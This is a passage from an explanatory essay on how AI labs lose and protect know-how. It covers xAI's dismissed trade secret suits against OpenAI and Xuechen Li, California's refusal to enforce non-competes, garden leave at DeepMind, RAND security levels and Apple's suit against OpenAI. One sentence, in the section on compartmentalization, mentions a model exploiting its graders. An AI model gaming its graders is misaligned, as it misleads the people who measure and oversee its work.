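Secrets lasted longer in older industries. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms in 1985 and found that rivals generally had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. In AI, followers took about four months to match o1 and eight weeks to match DeepSeek's RL score. If AI makes research twice as fast at every lab, a nine-month lead shrinks to four and a half months, and the secrets a recruit brings go out of date correspondingly sooner. Axios reports that some researchers already expect their bargaining power to fall as AI takes over more of the work.

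Judgement seems to last longer. Hugging Face engineers, for example, remembered an old data-shuffling bug. A lab that hires someone for such memories can't know in advance which ones it will need.

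## xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI and the legal limits on carrying knowledge

A researcher who moves from one frontier lab to another can legally use some, but not all, of what they learned at the first. In September 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued OpenAI. It alleged that OpenAI had unlawfully obtained source code, training methods and data-centre plans through eight former xAI employees. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the case twice, and xAI has appealed.

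### What counts as a trade secret

xAI sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law. As OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) explains, a company suing under this law has to allege that it owns a valid trade secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation means acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent.

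Almost any information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out. The settings for a training run could qualify, as could a list of failed ideas. But a competitor can use the same information if it discovers it independently or works it out from a legally obtained product. The DAPO team, for example, could have freely used DeepSeek's unusual clipping value if it had found the number through its own experiments.

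General skill is not a trade secret, even if a worker acquired it at an employer's expense. Courts treat it as the worker's own, partly because nobody could otherwise change jobs within a profession. The boundary is not sharp, but an engineer who has learned to spot a failing run from its loss curve can do so for any employer, while a learning-rate schedule that only one lab knows can still be that lab's secret, even if the engineer has memorised it.

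### The allegations against OpenAI

xAI said that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" meant to gain access to proprietary information, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit (2)* (2025). Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of posts by a Boston law firm, lists what xAI claimed as secrets. They included Grok's source code, its training and fine-tuning processes, the design of the clusters that run it, and methods for arranging power, cabling and cooling in data centres.

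The complaint focused on two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture. xAI alleged that both had copied source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted offers from OpenAI. It also alleged that a senior finance executive had taken a data-centre expansion plan to OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that none of this amounted to misconduct by the company. Li had never worked there, because OpenAI had withdrawn his offer. By xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the material before his first day at OpenAI. The other employees had only had access to confidential information at xAI, as most engineers do at any lab.

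### Why the judge dismissed the case

When a defendant asks for a dismissal this early, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers whether they support a plausible claim. Lin therefore didn't decide whether Li or Fraiture had taken anything.

In February 2026 Lin ruled that the complaint "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026). The complaint instead described eight people who had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI had stressed that some of them dealt with the same recruiter and copied files while negotiating their offers. According to Beck Reed Riden, Lin found that this didn't plausibly show that OpenAI had encouraged the copying.

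Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, but she replied that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The new complaint focused on a presentation Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted secrets related to Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, because OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training and knew that its next ChatGPT update couldn't compete on complex reasoning (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). OpenAI had said months earlier that the presentation never took place.

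Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026 and did not allow xAI to amend it again. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as writing that asking a candidate to discuss past work is "a routine part of the hiring process". She reasoned that such a request alone doesn't suggest an employer was trying to get confidential information, and that any other rule could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's previous work. xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed a secret. At most, it had described OpenAI passively receiving information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

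Beck Reed Riden suggests the claim would have been stronger if, for example, a recruiter had told candidates to bring confidential material or a job offer had depended on it. Labs still have wide latitude in interviews. An interview for an RL job will naturally cover how the candidate dealt with unstable training, and a good answer may teach the interviewer something. The candidate could breach a confidentiality agreement by answering, but under Lin's reasoning the lab isn't liable just for asking.

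On 13 July xAI gave notice that it would appeal the dismissal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The same day, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith. Courts rarely grant such requests, and in 2019 the Ninth Circuit reversed an award because there was no evidence of an improper motive.

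xAI's claim that OpenAI was behind in RL is weak evidence about either lab's know-how, since xAI needed to give OpenAI a motive. If OpenAI did lack something in mid-2025, it seems to have managed without Li. It had one of the two or three best models in the world a year later.

### The separate case against Li

xAI had sued Li himself on 28 August 2025, four weeks before it sued OpenAI. It alleged that Li, one of its first engineers, resigned three days after selling about $7 million of his shares. It also said that he had admitted in writing, with a lawyer present, to stealing secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li's court filings say that FBI agents had searched his home the day before and that he is the subject of a criminal investigation. Each count of trade secret theft carries up to ten years in prison.

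Lin, who also handles this case, quickly issued the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). It required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI had confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. Li invoked his right not to incriminate himself, and Lin allowed him to do so one question at a time.

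The ban on working for a competitor depended on what Li had in his possession, not on his skills. Once xAI had confirmed the deletion, the order would have let him do the same kind of research for OpenAI, as long as he didn't disclose or use xAI's confidential information.

Beck Reed Riden points out that the order also hurt xAI's case against OpenAI. Because Li never started work there, xAI had no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used anything he took. In June 2026 xAI was still suing Li, who denied wrongdoing.

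A lawsuit can discourage people from changing companies even if the company they join wins. Li lost a job offer and needed a criminal lawyer. OpenAI argues that xAI sued it to discourage employees from leaving, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). Other xAI engineers were still free to leave, but they had good reason to check their laptops for company files first.

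### Non-compete clauses and notice periods

A company could avoid these arguments by having its staff promise not to join a competitor for a year after leaving. Most American states enforce such non-compete clauses to some extent, but California has refused to enforce them since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Its law voids any contract that stops people from practising a lawful profession. OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI staff are in California, so the rule covers most moves between American frontier labs.

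California also rejects inevitable disclosure, a substitute for non-competes that some other states accept. Under that doctrine, a court can bar people from a new job because they could hardly do it without using their old employer's secrets. A California appeals court refused to adopt it in 2002, reasoning that it would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete.

Some evidence suggests that the rule makes people change jobs more often. In 2006 the economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Clusters elsewhere in the state also had high rates, which suggests that the law matters and not just Silicon Valley's culture. But the economists found no such difference in other industries, so the law can't be the whole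 explanation.

British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than necessary. Employers can also require long notice periods and put departing staff on garden leave, when they are paid to stay at home but remain employees and can't start working for a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using such terms to keep some of its British staff away from rivals. Restrictions of six months were common for people working on Gemini, and some senior researchers faced a year. Google said it used non-competes selectively.

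These delays greatly reduce the value of secrets. Even if DeepMind were nine months ahead of a rival, what a recruit knew would lose most of its value during six months of garden leave. Google can also impose the leave without proving that anyone took or used anything. The delay weakens a researcher's judgement much less, although missing half a year of practice must do some harm in such a fast-moving field.

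### Proving that a closed model uses a secret

If its case had survived, xAI would next have had to show that OpenAI's models used xAI's methods. In many industries, this kind of copying is visible in the competitor's product. Beck Reed Riden cites a software case that a judge allowed to proceed because the rival's program had the same odd bugs as the original.

In another case, the self-driving company WeRide accused former executives of taking its code to a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving that WeRide's expert said it could not have developed independently in that time. AllRide also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, like WeRide but unlike most competitors. The judge granted WeRide an injunction.

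Speed would be much weaker evidence against an AI lab. Followers such as the DAPO team have often matched new results within weeks or months, so an expert would struggle to argue that fast progress must involve theft. There is also rarely an equivalent of the radar, because someone using a closed model can't see its training code.

Beck Reed Riden gives some weight to the fact that even the developers of AI models don't fully understand how they work, but this is probably a smaller obstacle than it sounds. A lab's training code and experiment logs are readable, and they would show if the lab had switched to a competitor's clipping value a week after a recruit arrived. But xAI could demand those records only in discovery, when each side has to give the other its evidence. To reach discovery, it already needed facts suggesting that OpenAI had acquired or used its secrets.

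Even with the records, a remembered number would be hard to trace, because it could have come from the recruit, a paper or the lab's own tests. A recent ruling may make these cases harder for the companies that sue. In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit overturned a $40 million verdict because the trial judge had told jurors that the accused company had to prove the claimed secrets could have been discovered lawfully, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. If the burden falls on the owner instead, an AI lab that sues would have to show that others couldn't readily have found its method, even though others in the field often publish something similar months later.

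### What stricter security would cost

A lab that can't rely on the courts can limit what each employee knows. In a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for algorithmic insights, each meant to withstand a more capable adversary than the last. They set out what each level would probably require, without recommending one, so that a lab can decide which insights are worth the effort of protecting.

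The main principle is compartmentalization, which gets stricter from the second level up, so that fewer people know a whole method and fewer machines hold it. The first two levels are mostly good practice that many frontier labs may already follow. The third adds formal data classification, insider-threat detection programmes, and a segmented network. An ordinary company could probably still work this way.

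The top two levels would require researchers to work in isolated facilities, shielded so that the equipment's electromagnetic signals can't escape, and to undergo background checks to government standards. The lab would restrict their travel and whom they could talk to. Some of this might be impossible without a government's help. China already has similar travel controls on AI staff.

A lab can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but researchers need insights to do their jobs and share them in meetings, documents and code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect protecting insights to reduce productivity more than protecting weights. A lab might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights.

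Compartmentalization would probably damage collective knowledge the most. The people who build graders need to hear from those who watch the model exploit those graders, and new engineers learn by seeing how others deal with a failing run. Strict rules would make it harder for the remaining staff to help each other, even though they would also make departing employees less useful to competitors.

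Suppose, for illustration, that the rules delay followers by an extra two months but slow the lab's own progress by 10%. The lab gains the two months once but loses 1.2 months of progress every year, so after about 20 months it would be worse off than without the rules. This calculation overstates the lab's loss if followers depend heavily on its discoveries, because they would then slow down as well.

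### Files and experience

Courts have been much more willing to act over files and physical objects than over what people know. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over plans for consumer devices. Apple alleged that OpenAI's hardware chief, a former Apple employee, had told Apple staff to bring designs and prototypes to their job interviews. Lin had found that xAI's complaint lacked this sort of allegation about OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI denies Apple's claims and says Apple is trying to stop its staff from leaving.

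In October Edward Davila, the judge in that case, said he was "highly likely" to bar the use of Apple's proprietary information (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). He was more doubtful about Apple's request to inspect every device that might contain its secrets. OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed material and to have 14 employees' devices copied for examination (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). Neither measure stops the more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI from using their hardware design experience.

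For AI labs, this means the law is best at protecting knowledge recorded in files, such as code. Copying a code base leaves traces, and a judge can order someone to delete the copy. A secret that fits in one sentence has the same protection in theory, but a lab will rarely be able to prove that a former employee passed it on.

The law gives tacit knowledge almost no protection. Much of it counts as general skill, and a company that sues has to identify its secret precisely enough for the defendant to respond, which is impossible if nobody can put the knowledge into words. The law also does little to protect collective knowledge when a whole team leaves. Lin didn't treat eight departures at around the same time as evidence of wrongdoing. A California lab that wants to keep its experienced engineers away from competitors therefore has to persuade them to stay.
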